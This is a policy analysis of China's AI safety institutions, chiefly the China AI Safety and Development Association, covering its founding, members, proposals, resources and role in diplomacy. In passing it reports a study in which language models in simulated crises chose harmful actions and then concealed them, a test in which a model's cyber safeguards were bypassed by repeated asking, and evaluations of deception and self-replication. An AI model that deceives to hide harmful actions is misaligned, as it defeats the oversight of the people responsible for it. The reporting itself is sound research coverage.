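Beijing followed in September with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng. Its first projects were a system for assessing the ethics and safety of AI and a "Safe AI Foundation Model". The institute's Chinese name translates more directly as "laboratory", but it chose to abbreviate its English name as Beijing-AISI. In October it hosted a meeting with the British institute. Elmgren and Guest read all this as a fairly open bid for national status. The name and the meeting support that reading, although a city institute might also use a familiar abbreviation just to help foreigners understand what it does.

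Neither new body had a record comparable to those of older organisations, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* covers in detail. For that study, Elmgren and Guest searched English-language reporting, Chinese search engines and Chinese government websites for institutions with government links that did at least one of the main jobs of the British and American institutes. They considered five of these the most promising partners for foreign institutes.

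| Organisation | Backing | Work it shared with the British and American institutes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | MIIT | Research and testing, standards, international cooperation | Tested eight language models on 7,343 questions in early 2024 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The state | Research and testing, standards, international cooperation | Built a benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons |
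| BAAI | Beijing city government and MOST | Research and testing, standards, international cooperation | Runs FlagEval, a platform for evaluating models |
| Technical Committee 260 (TC260) | The national standards body | Standards | Wrote the September 2024 framework with the loss-of-control scenario |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Tsinghua University | International cooperation | Holds a yearly forum for Chinese and foreign experts |

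Three of the five already did all three kinds of work, but they had different patrons, so it was hard to choose one on merit without offending the backers of the other two. Elmgren and Guest thought some other organisations, though important in China, were poor partners for foreign institutes. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has close links to the military, and the CAC is the country's main online censor.

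### An agency, a city institute or a network

A new state agency on the British model would have done the most for testing. It would have had its own staff and given foreign governments a single point of contact, and the ministry that housed it would have gained influence over AI policy. The central government would have had to pay for it. The agency could not have compelled developers to do anything unless the government also gave it regulatory powers.

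In China the CAC already holds those powers. Under rules from July 2023, companies must register chatbots and image generators before offering them to the public. They must test each model against the required question bank and give officials access to it before launch, and both the provincial and national internet regulators must approve it. Companies registered 238 systems in 2024, bringing the total to 302. A new agency could have stopped a dangerous model only if the CAC gave up some of this authority or agreed to act on the agency's findings.

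Promoting a city institute or an existing laboratory would have been quicker, since some of the staff and buildings were already in place. The host city would have gained prestige and, presumably, kept paying much of the bill, perhaps with help from Beijing ministries. The institute might also have had some leverage over local developers. Beijing and Shanghai rank as provinces, so each city's internet regulator has to approve local models and could have asked the institute to test them for safety first. The institute would not have had this leverage over developers in other provinces. A laboratory that builds its own models, as BAAI does, would also have found it awkward to test its competitors' models.

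A network required the least from everyone. It needed little or no new money, and its members' leaders would gain a national title and a platform abroad. It could not itself compel developers to do anything, but it could have some influence through its members. CAICT, for example, helps run the main alliance of Chinese AI companies, and those companies have a commercial reason to take CAICT's tests because they can show customers the scores.

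These differences matter for the advocates' two arguments. A network could give China a voice abroad almost immediately, because it needed only a name, a list of members and a spokesperson. It did much less for testing, because it added no testers.

### Why the network won

It is well documented that several groups wanted the role and that the result was a network of existing institutions, but the reason for this choice is less certain. Singer and colleagues argue that a network saved the government from "picking winners" and left the Party free to change its approach later. Their interviews with dozens of people give this explanation some weight, but they do not quote an official giving this reason. Elmgren and Guest wrote in November 2024 only that officials *may* have been manoeuvring against each other over the institute's location, staff and goals.

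The outcome fits this explanation. CnAISDA's members include CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the three organisations with the broadest claims, so nobody had to rank them. No ministry had to give anything up either, since the CAC kept its power to approve models and MIIT kept its own testing body. It is an inference that the founders chose a network in order to avoid a fight between ministries, but a reasonable one given how many ministries had a stake in AI policy.

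Neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory became a member, although they had made the most visible bids. This is strange if the aim was to keep everyone happy. Perhaps the founders thought the two were too new, or too local for a national body. Both also had a connection to the network through older members, Zeng's Institute of Automation and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Excluding both at least avoided favouring one over the other.

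China's leaders may also have cared about appearances. Elmgren and Guest point out that copying a British and American invention would be awkward for a country that wants to lead on AI governance, and that founding an institute to join a Western club would be embarrassing if the club then refused to admit China. A network looked less like a copy, and a refusal would have been less embarrassing. France and India announced networks of their own in January 2025, before the Chinese network launched, but they are very unlikely to have been the source of the idea, because Zeng had shown his slide four months earlier.

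### Did China need a new institute?

There is a good case that China did not need a national AI safety institute. The CAC could already keep a model off the market. Concordia AI had also counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of 2024, and at least three state-backed research institutions had published tests for frontier risks. Even Elmgren and Guest, who saw real disadvantages in having no institute, thought foreigners could get many of the same benefits on narrow subjects, such as biological weapons, by talking to CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

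The compulsory tests and the tests for extreme risks were mostly separate. TC260's February 2024 guidance for the compulsory tests encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but did not require any specific tests for them. When the committee began turning the guidance into a national standard, which carries more authority, the first draft left those risks out. BAAI's FlagEval checked whether a model's answers harmed the national image but not whether the model could cause harm on its own. CAICT's questions covered dangerous chemicals and hostility to humans, but CAICT published the scores without naming the models.

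The more direct way to fix this was to add tests for extreme risks to the standard that companies must meet before launch, which TC260 could do with help from the laboratories that had already designed such tests. A new institute would not necessarily have fixed the problem. The sceptics therefore probably had the better argument on testing, but their answer on representation was weaker, because a censor and a standards committee are poorly suited to speak for Chinese scientists abroad.

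Existing institutions have since partly taken up the scientists' concerns. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The official position may have shifted again by September 2026, when *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. TC260 released the third version of its safety framework that month.

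## The China AI Safety and Development Association: founding, members and record

CnAISDA first appeared publicly on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It has since organised a plenary session and a closed-door workshop in Shanghai, but there is no public sign that it has staff or money of its own.

### The launch in Paris

Andrew Yao and Xue Lan lead the two institutes that organised the event, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. More than 150 people registered to attend, and the organisers claimed an online audience of over 140,000, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue, who chaired the event, told the audience that the new body was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute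 and would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with its foreign counterparts.

Yao said China's safety research teams were growing, but several of the Chinese speakers spent more time discussing development. Hu Guodong, who directs an AI evaluation laboratory at MIIT, described uses of AI in farming and healthcare. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, said the purpose of security was to create good conditions for innovation. Max Tegmark, whose comments had prompted enthusiasm at the Beijing conference eight months earlier for a Chinese institute, gave the bluntest warning. He said researchers were neglecting ways to control advanced AI, and he wanted powerful systems to meet safety standards before release, as medicines and nuclear plants must.

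Fu Ying had revealed the network's existence the day before, at a Tony Blair Institute forum in Paris. When someone asked her why China had no AI safety institute, she replied that China had set up an equivalent "with government support", according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She said the founders had chosen a network so that everyone could take part and share information. This is the closest thing to an official explanation of the choice. It is more flattering than the theory that the government did not want to pick a winner, but compatible with it.

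China had sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the summit as Xi Jinping's special representative. He was much more senior than the vice minister who went to Bletchley. State media covered the launch extensively, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed CnAISDA, so the claim of official support initially relied on statements by its own leaders.

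### The eight founding members

Concordia AI sorts the founders into three types, which the table follows.

| Type | Member | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University | The contact address, and Yao, Xue and Fu |
| | Peking University | Academic standing; no specific role is known |
| | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi and his work on AI ethics and safety |
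| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Model evaluation and a major annual conference |
| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests for extreme risks and a framework for managing them |
| | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research on how AI agents behave, under Yao |
| Government think tanks | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Model tests, standards and ties to AI companies |
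| | China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Services to government and industry bodies |

CnAISDA is centred on Tsinghua, where it lists its address and phone number. By October 2025 its leaders included Fu, Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Four of the seven are at Tsinghua. At least four of the seven (Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu) had signed some version of the one-third call.

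The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is small compared with the other laboratories, but it does the kind of work the scientists asked for. In March 2025, researchers from the institute and from Xu Wei's group at Tsinghua published a study of AI agents in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 language models. Concordia AI reports that many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up, and that models with stronger reasoning were often more prone to deception.

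CCID is unlike the other members. It belongs to MIIT, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor industry association, and does some work for the military industry. Before joining, it had played little part in international discussions of AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have joined to provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or to argue for development in a group with many advocates of safety. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

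### The six proposals

At the launch CnAISDA presented an *Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development*. The organisers left it out of their long account of the day, but Singer and colleagues reproduce the English and Chinese texts. It makes six proposals:

1. **Governance.** The United Nations should be the main forum for consultation, while safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. Countries should be able to follow the most advanced systems and curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
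2. **Misuse.** Countries should cooperate against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
3. **Severe risks.** Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines and arrange early warning of systems that could be catastrophic for humanity or threaten its existence. Countries should invest more in safety research and development.
4. **Transparency.** Research institutions, companies and governments should share information about standards, regulation and research.
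5. **Technical safeguards.** Governments should support international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks.
6. **Capacity.** Leading AI countries should help developing ones with infrastructure, safety-testing platforms and policy exchanges.

The third proposal is the closest CnAISDA came to the one-third call. It encourages countries, presumably including China, to invest more in safety technology, but it specifies no share, amount or date, so any increase would satisfy it. It also contains no requests to companies. The CnAISDA leaders who signed the one-third call may have decided that eight institutions with government support could not endorse a number that the government had not accepted. This is a guess, because there is no public account of the drafting.

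The word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, which further weakens the request. The Chinese text uses the phrase "*anquan* technology" in both the third and fifth proposals, but the English text has "AI safety technologies" in one and "AI security research networks" in the other.

The request for early warning is bolder because it adds existential risk to the "serious, even catastrophic, harm" that Britain, China and the other signatories had spoken of at Bletchley. The English version calls for scientists and governments to set early warning *thresholds*, which suggests a test result or ability that would trigger an alarm, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning about such systems. Someone would have to define a threshold, measure models against it and decide what happens when one crosses it, but the initiative assigns none of these jobs.

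The first proposal is also in some tension with what Fu said in Paris. The Chinese version refers to having the means to stop the "distribution" of dangerous models. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Yet Fu defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, who was on her panel and worried about misuse. She argued in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025) that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities sooner. Bengio accepted that it makes problems easier to spot. Both points can be true, but a country that wanted to stop the distribution of dangerous models would have to test them before anyone published them.

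In July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for more investment in research on safety, transparency and interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers). Concordia AI pointed out that the plan had no publicly identified government body to carry it out.

### The name

The English name puts safety before development, reversing the order in the Chinese name, which Zeng's 2024 slide rendered literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name also drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

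Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home, and that "association" might help to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The first explanation is plausible, because officials in China are supposed to balance the two goals and "development" makes a safety body easier to defend. But the founders used the English name inconsistently. The day after the launch, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance put "Development" first in an English headline and "Safety" first further down the same page. Fu also called the body a "Network" in English. At least in the first weeks, this looks more like an unsettled translation than a deliberate message. By July 2026 Tsinghua was using the present English name consistently.

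"Network" is the more accurate word for CnAISDA. Geopolitechs, a site whose author attended several of the Paris side events, described it after the launch as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body.

### Legal status, backing and resources

CnAISDA's legal status is unclear. Just before the launch, DigiChina found no clear indication that CnAISDA was a formal government office, though some of its members belong to ministries and the state supervises all of them. The association's website named ten experts but did not give their roles or name a director. It is not publicly known whether CnAISDA has since registered as a separate legal entity.

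In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation-driven development at the NDRC, said in Shanghai that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation of government backing by an official. The statement fits the suspicion that the NDRC was behind the network, but Huo did not name a department, and "support" could mean permission without funding.

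The latest direct evidence on CnAISDA's resources is from 2025. In June, Singer and two colleagues found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget. In October, the same three researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA still lacked dedicated staff, its own budget and a Chinese-language website. The October article updates their earlier findings but does not independently confirm them.

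No later statement about staff or money has been found. In July 2026, Tsinghua University still described CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" with the same eight founders. Three of the four co-hosts of the association's workshop that month were Tsinghua institutes, as one would expect if the members' own employees did the work.

CnAISDA's members probably paid for the events in Paris and Shanghai out of their own budgets. But no published total shows whether anyone's safety budget rose when CnAISDA began.

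### Comparison with other institutes

CnAISDA looks tiny next to the British institute, which had £50 million a year and more than 100 staff in mid-2025. CnAISDA had no known budget, and no plausible revision to the British figures would close the gap.

CnAISDA has not published a test of any model. By contrast, *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, reported in July 2026 that the British institute had tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Testers could get around its cybersecurity safeguards simply by asking again.

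Its members do test models, however, and leaving them out would understate the Chinese effort. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published an evaluation of 18 leading models, covering risks such as help with biological weapons, self-replication and strategic deception. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. CAICT has since invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports. These organisations would probably have done the work without CnAISDA, since several had started before it existed.

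CnAISDA is better compared with the networks in Canada, France and India, and by that standard its lack of a new agency is not unusual. It differs in stating more ambitious concerns. Its first public document included catastrophic and existential risks. According to Singer and colleagues, neither France nor India mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their networks in January 2025. The four networks' similar structure does not show whether they have similar funding.

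### From the 2025 plenary to the 2026 workshop

After Paris, CnAISDA's next major public event was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It was one of the conference's two plenaries and, according to Concordia AI, the first main forum or plenary there to focus explicitly on AI safety. An executive vice mayor of Shanghai opened the session, and the speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and the heads of CAICT and CCID.

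Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hinton and Bengio had often given similar warnings, but Yu's was more significant because of CAICT's role in testing and standards.

The session also produced a revised set of the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. The first five commitments, which include safety testing and dedicated safety teams, stayed the same. The sixth had been to advance frontier safety research, particularly for AI agents and for AI in robots and other physical machines. The new version is broader and calls for companies to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and assess misuse in high-risk settings, but it no longer mentions those two technologies or specifies the frontier risks. A new seventh commitment is to take part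 in international dialogue.

It is not entirely clear who accepted the revision. Concordia AI reports that CAICT's website showed five new companies, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms firm ZTE, alongside the original 17. AI Frontiers says that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was conspicuously absent from the second round. The website may have kept listing the original signatories whether or not they endorsed the new text. CnAISDA provided the occasion for the revision and lent its name, but CAICT and its industry alliance had run the commitments from the beginning. Since March, CAICT had been collecting examples of how companies carried them out.

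No separate CnAISDA event is publicly known from between August 2025 and June 2026. The network may still have been active, because much of its work is dialogue with foreigners, which often takes place in private, and English-language coverage of the network is sparse.

Other Chinese bodies were meanwhile doing work that a safety institute might do. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported on 13 July that the authorities had started building a benchmark to test AI models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). It is unknown whether CnAISDA is involved.

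AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement with China that month, ahead of the 2026 conference in Shanghai, to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization in the city. This gave China a second body for AI diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that the planned organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance, but it is not clear that this has happened. Both may have a role, because an organisation of governments, many of them from developing countries, is poorly suited to technical talks with the British or Singaporean institutes.

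CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure at the conference on the evening of 18 July. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies. According to Tsinghua University, Yao opened the workshop by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models.

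The talks that followed were more technical than most of those in Paris. Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for safety capability. Participants discussed how countries might recognise each other's safety standards and what role safety institutes should play. According to the Tsinghua account, CnAISDA will "continue to advance research" on evaluating frontier AI and promote safety standards, as well as represent China abroad. At the launch, the emphasis had been almost entirely on representation. However, the research presented in 2026 was still the members' own, and the account mentions no project that they had undertaken jointly as CnAISDA.

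No joint test between the association and a foreign institute is publicly known either. Individual members have had some such contact. BAAI, for example, has worked with Singapore on adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Working with the Americans is harder because in March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage exchanges because the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI.

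The July workshop is CnAISDA's last known activity. No later event, appointment of a director or publication under its own name had surfaced by early October 2026.

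## Two readings of the association: a foothold for safety advocates or a diplomatic front

CnAISDA has no known staff, budget or published tests, but it can still matter through what it does for the people who lead it or the government that supports it. On one reading, it is a foothold for scientists who fear a catastrophe and are using the official standing they have gained to change Chinese policy. On the other, it is a diplomatic front that got Beijing a seat at foreign meetings on AI safety while giving up almost nothing. Both readings can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations of what Chinese regulators will do next.

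### The case for a foothold

CnAISDA's leaders were worried about advanced AI long before the association existed. In 2019, Fu Ying led work on principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. Xue Lan's advisory body at MOST published its norm on human control two years later. In July 2024, Xue led the drafting of a paper in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good. The Oxford signatories, who did not include Xue, had used the same idea eight months earlier. This is a small example of an idea moving from an international statement into a Chinese institutional paper.

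These people lacked a national title. A professor who tells a minister that AI might escape human control carries more weight as a leader of China's counterpart to the British institute than as an individual giving a personal opinion. Singer and colleagues expect the association to have most of its effect through the added influence of its members and experts. If they are right, its lack of staff is not a serious objection, since the members already employ researchers.

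Official statements also moved closer to the advocates' position after the Paris launch. In March 2025 Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, compared AI development to opening Pandora's box and called for cooperation with the United States. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, discussed AI risks the following month. By July 2026 Xi Jinping was saying publicly that AI must stay under human control.

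The advocates did not have to persuade the Party to give up growth. Singer and colleagues argue that ideas about safety spread between countries most easily when they fit the receiving country's interests. China's internet controls keep most foreign chatbots away from ordinary users, so a dangerous Chinese model could worry the leadership more than an American one. The scientists would then only need to convince officials that an uncontrolled Chinese system threatens the Party as well as humanity.

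### The case for a diplomatic front

The government allowed the association to speak for China but gave it no known funding or power over companies. Some observers had expected the Third Plenum's call for AI oversight to produce an institute that tested models domestically, but the association was closer to an "engagement platform", as Singer, Elmgren and Guest put it in AI Frontiers.

The timing also suited Beijing. At the Paris summit where CnAISDA debuted, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". China could look like the more responsible power by sending respected scientists to talk about catastrophic risk, without having to restrict any Chinese developers.

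The Chinese government, meanwhile, had other priorities. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, and Singer and colleagues think its immediate concern in those years was controlling content. It drafted strict rules on generative AI in 2023, but the final version was looser and gave development the same emphasis as safety, at a time when the Party wanted to revive the economy after the Covid lockdowns. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Xi and Premier Li Qiang met the company's chief executive, and the leadership pressed for faster adoption of AI.

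The diplomatic-front reading does not easily explain the text that CnAISDA presented in Paris. The French and Indian announcements had left out loss of control, so China did not need to raise existential risk to get a seat, but the text raised it anyway. The simplest explanation is that the drafters believed the risk was real, although they may also have been writing for Western scientists who would like to see it included.

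### What Singer, Elmgren and Guest conclude

The most detailed study of the association supports parts of both readings. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues called its creation a significant victory for people who had long warned of catastrophic risk, and described those people's concern as authentic. They also thought the government probably backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and compared the association to a passport. These views are compatible because the advocates and the government could have wanted the same body for different reasons.

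They proposed the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as an early test of how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. By October they had seen some progress, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks and a slightly expanded set of company pledges. But Li Qiang had used the conference to promote an international organisation for AI cooperation, and later, in New York, he announced a programme to spread the use of AI in other countries' economies. The three researchers concluded in AI Frontiers that safety came second to growth in both China's domestic and foreign policy. They wrote that the association itself had so far done little of substance about global risks.

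So in four months they moved some way towards the diplomatic reading without abandoning the other one. They left open whether the association's leaders could use their new standing to change domestic policy. The disagreement depends mostly on that question, because if the advocates have changed policy, it hardly matters that Beijing supported them for the sake of appearances, and if they have not, their sincerity makes little difference to how Chinese companies build AI.

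### Whether the advocates changed domestic policy

Influence of this kind might show in a policy's wording, its timing or the people who made it. None of these would prove influence, because Chinese officials and scientists follow the same foreign news and can reach the same conclusion separately. TC260, the standards committee, published its first framework with a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, five months before CnAISDA's launch in Paris, so CnAISDA cannot be the reason loss of control entered Chinese policy documents. The scientists could be, since they had been campaigning for nearly a year when the framework was published.

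In April 2025, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. According to the official readout, which Singer and colleagues quote, the leaders discussed "unprecedented risks and challenges" and the need for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. This wording is the best evidence linking the leadership to the advocates, because CnAISDA had asked for early warning of catastrophic systems two months before. Singer and colleagues think the group may be influencing the leadership, but they infer this from the language and do not trace it to any person.

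The readout's language and the session's timing are weak evidence for the foothold reading. The language has another likely source, since Chinese officials routinely prescribe monitoring, warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics, and the Third Plenum had already put AI alongside such hazards in July 2024. CnAISDA had also asked for warning about a specific kind of AI system, while the quoted passage from the readout could apply to almost any AI risk. R1's success had given the leaders ample reason to hold a session on AI in early 2025, with or without the association.

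Li Qiang launched the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, at the same conference where CnAISDA held its plenary session. Both the plan and the association's Paris initiative encourage more investment in safety research and help for countries with less AI capacity. CnAISDA's panels in Shanghai also added some substance to the plan, with Chinese and foreign experts discussing technical verification and systemic risks from AI agents. AI Frontiers suggests that many in the audience were hearing about these subjects for the first time.

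But the influence may have run from the government to the association. China had launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before Britain and the United States announced their institutes, and it had preferred to work through the United Nations long before that. A group of state-backed institutions writing its first public document would naturally borrow from the government's existing position. The request for investment in safety is the part most likely to have come from the scientists. The plan also offered foreign governments an alternative to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, which is enough to explain its emphasis on cooperation.

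TC260's working group on AI safety met for the first time in March 2026, chaired by Zhou Bowen, one of CnAISDA's leaders. A shared leader links the two bodies more strongly than any similarity of wording. An early draft of TC260's standard for the compulsory pre-release tests had left out long-term risks. Zhou's laboratory has tested models for such risks, so he knows how the standard could cover them.

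He might well have got the job without CnAISDA, since he already ran one of the country's main state-backed laboratories. He is not among the four CnAISDA leaders known to have signed the one-third call. His "45-degree law" is the idea that safety and capability advance together, which suits a government that wants both. Even so, a person who takes extreme risks seriously now leads a group that can affect what companies have to do. A compulsory test for one of those risks, with a pass mark, would be much better evidence of influence than the appointment.

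TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September 2026, six months after the working group first met. The timing and the people involved suggest a connection, though it is unclear how much Zhou's group contributed. The regulator's reported warnings about loss of control and biological risks match two of the advocates' main concerns. As in 2024, companies do not have to satisfy the framework to launch a model.

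The cyber incidents of 2026 are the main rival explanation. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, published an essay that cited Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. The essay warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social harm, according to Concordia's newsletter issue *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. After a year of news about AI-assisted hacking, officials would not have needed a scientist's advice to take the subject more seriously.

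Cyber incidents explain the attention to biological risks less well. A possible explanation is that the think tank's essay drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the British government commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Zeng Yi sat on the report's expert panel, and Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior adviser. The scientists may have had some of their influence indirectly, by helping to write the foreign literature that Chinese policy analysts then cited, though this influence would be almost impossible to measure.

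In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published an essay that puts political security first. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, discusses it in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Nothing in the essay's wording or authorship connects it to the scientists, whose joint statements concern harm to humanity, not the Party's hold on power. The essay's timing is a reason for caution about Framework 3.0, because one of the country's most powerful security officials set out a different order of priorities in the same month that the standards committee updated its guidance.

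The essay does not refute the foothold reading, since Party doctrine under Xi has long treated political security as the foundation of all other security. A minister in Chen's position could believe that AI might escape human control and still begin with the Party. But unlike the advocates, he controls a ministry. If testing for political content and testing for extreme risks ever compete for the same staff and money, it is fairly clear that he would put political content first.

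Together, these documents support a modest version of the foothold reading. The advocates have probably helped shape the vocabulary of Chinese policy, and one of the association's leaders now chairs a group with influence over standards. But their efforts are not known to have produced any binding rule on extreme risks. Their influence seems to have come mostly from posts and connections they already had at MOST, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA may have added some prestige, but there is little evidence that the association itself has affected domestic policy.

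### The World AI Cooperation Organization

If Beijing wanted the association mainly for diplomacy, it should appear where China conducts its AI diplomacy. It appears in contacts with other countries' safety institutes, such as the July 2026 workshop in Shanghai, but not in China's larger AI diplomacy projects.

Li Qiang announced China's support for a World AI Cooperation Organization in the speech where he launched the Action Plan. A year later, in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to establish it in Shanghai. Its members are states, so the Chinese government represents China there, though it is unclear which ministry will lead. The association has no publicly known role in the organization.

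Xi's speech at the conference that month suggests that he wants this kind of diplomacy to focus on access to AI. He encouraged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, as an alternative to expensive Western systems. He also spoke of human control in Shanghai, but China is mostly offering these governments access to AI, and specialists in catastrophic risk are not especially useful for that.

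The comparison supports the claim that Beijing committed little to CnAISDA. The government took a year to go from announcing a separate organisation to reaching an agreement on it with 29 states. By then, CnAISDA was 17 months old and still had no publicly named director. The comparison also counts against the view that CnAISDA is China's main front in AI diplomacy, because the government built the other organisation for the audience it seems to care about most.

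### The dialogue with the United States

American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI risks in May 2024. Later that year the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but formal talks then stopped for about two years. Some of the people who pressed for talks in the months before they resumed were close to the association. Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. A month earlier in Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who has no known role in CnAISDA, asked for the official dialogue to restart.

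The two presidents agreed to restart it when Donald Trump visited China in mid-May. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state groups. He expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

Shortly before that summit, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua, published a list of realistic subjects. She thought a sweeping agreement was out of reach and preferred narrow ones:

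- technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety;
- joint or parallel exercises that simulate AI-related crises;
- talks on terminology and ways of classifying risk;
- a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents.

The governments have since taken up two of these. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The subjects he has suggested for later talks include AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Yao and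 Ya-Qin Zhang had discussed similar misuse at the London meeting in April.

This match is closer than any in the domestic documents, but it does not show that Xiao or the scientists caused it. That May, another Chinese expert, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, asked for incident reporting and exchanges on evaluation. The American side had wanted from the beginning to discuss non-state groups, and an emergency hotline is an obvious proposal for two nuclear powers.

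Cai added the condition that China would not accept a passive place in a risk-assessment system that the United States had designed alone. Beijing might therefore value Chinese safety experts even if it does not share their fears, because a country with its own tests and testers can dispute the method instead of only accepting or rejecting the results. That gives the government a practical reason to support safety research at home, and it is one of the few reasons to expect more money for the scientists if the association is a diplomatic front.

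The foreign ministry, Fu's old employer, led the Chinese delegation in 2024, but officials from elsewhere in the government lead the new talks, which run through the trade negotiation channel. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders of the September round, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* attributes the dialogue to meetings between the two men. The foreign ministry still comments on the dialogue, and its spokesman Guo Jiakun has used it to repeat that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. The association has no publicly known seat in the talks.

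American officials treated the AI dialogue session planned for November as the first, while the Chinese side counted it as the next after one already held. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

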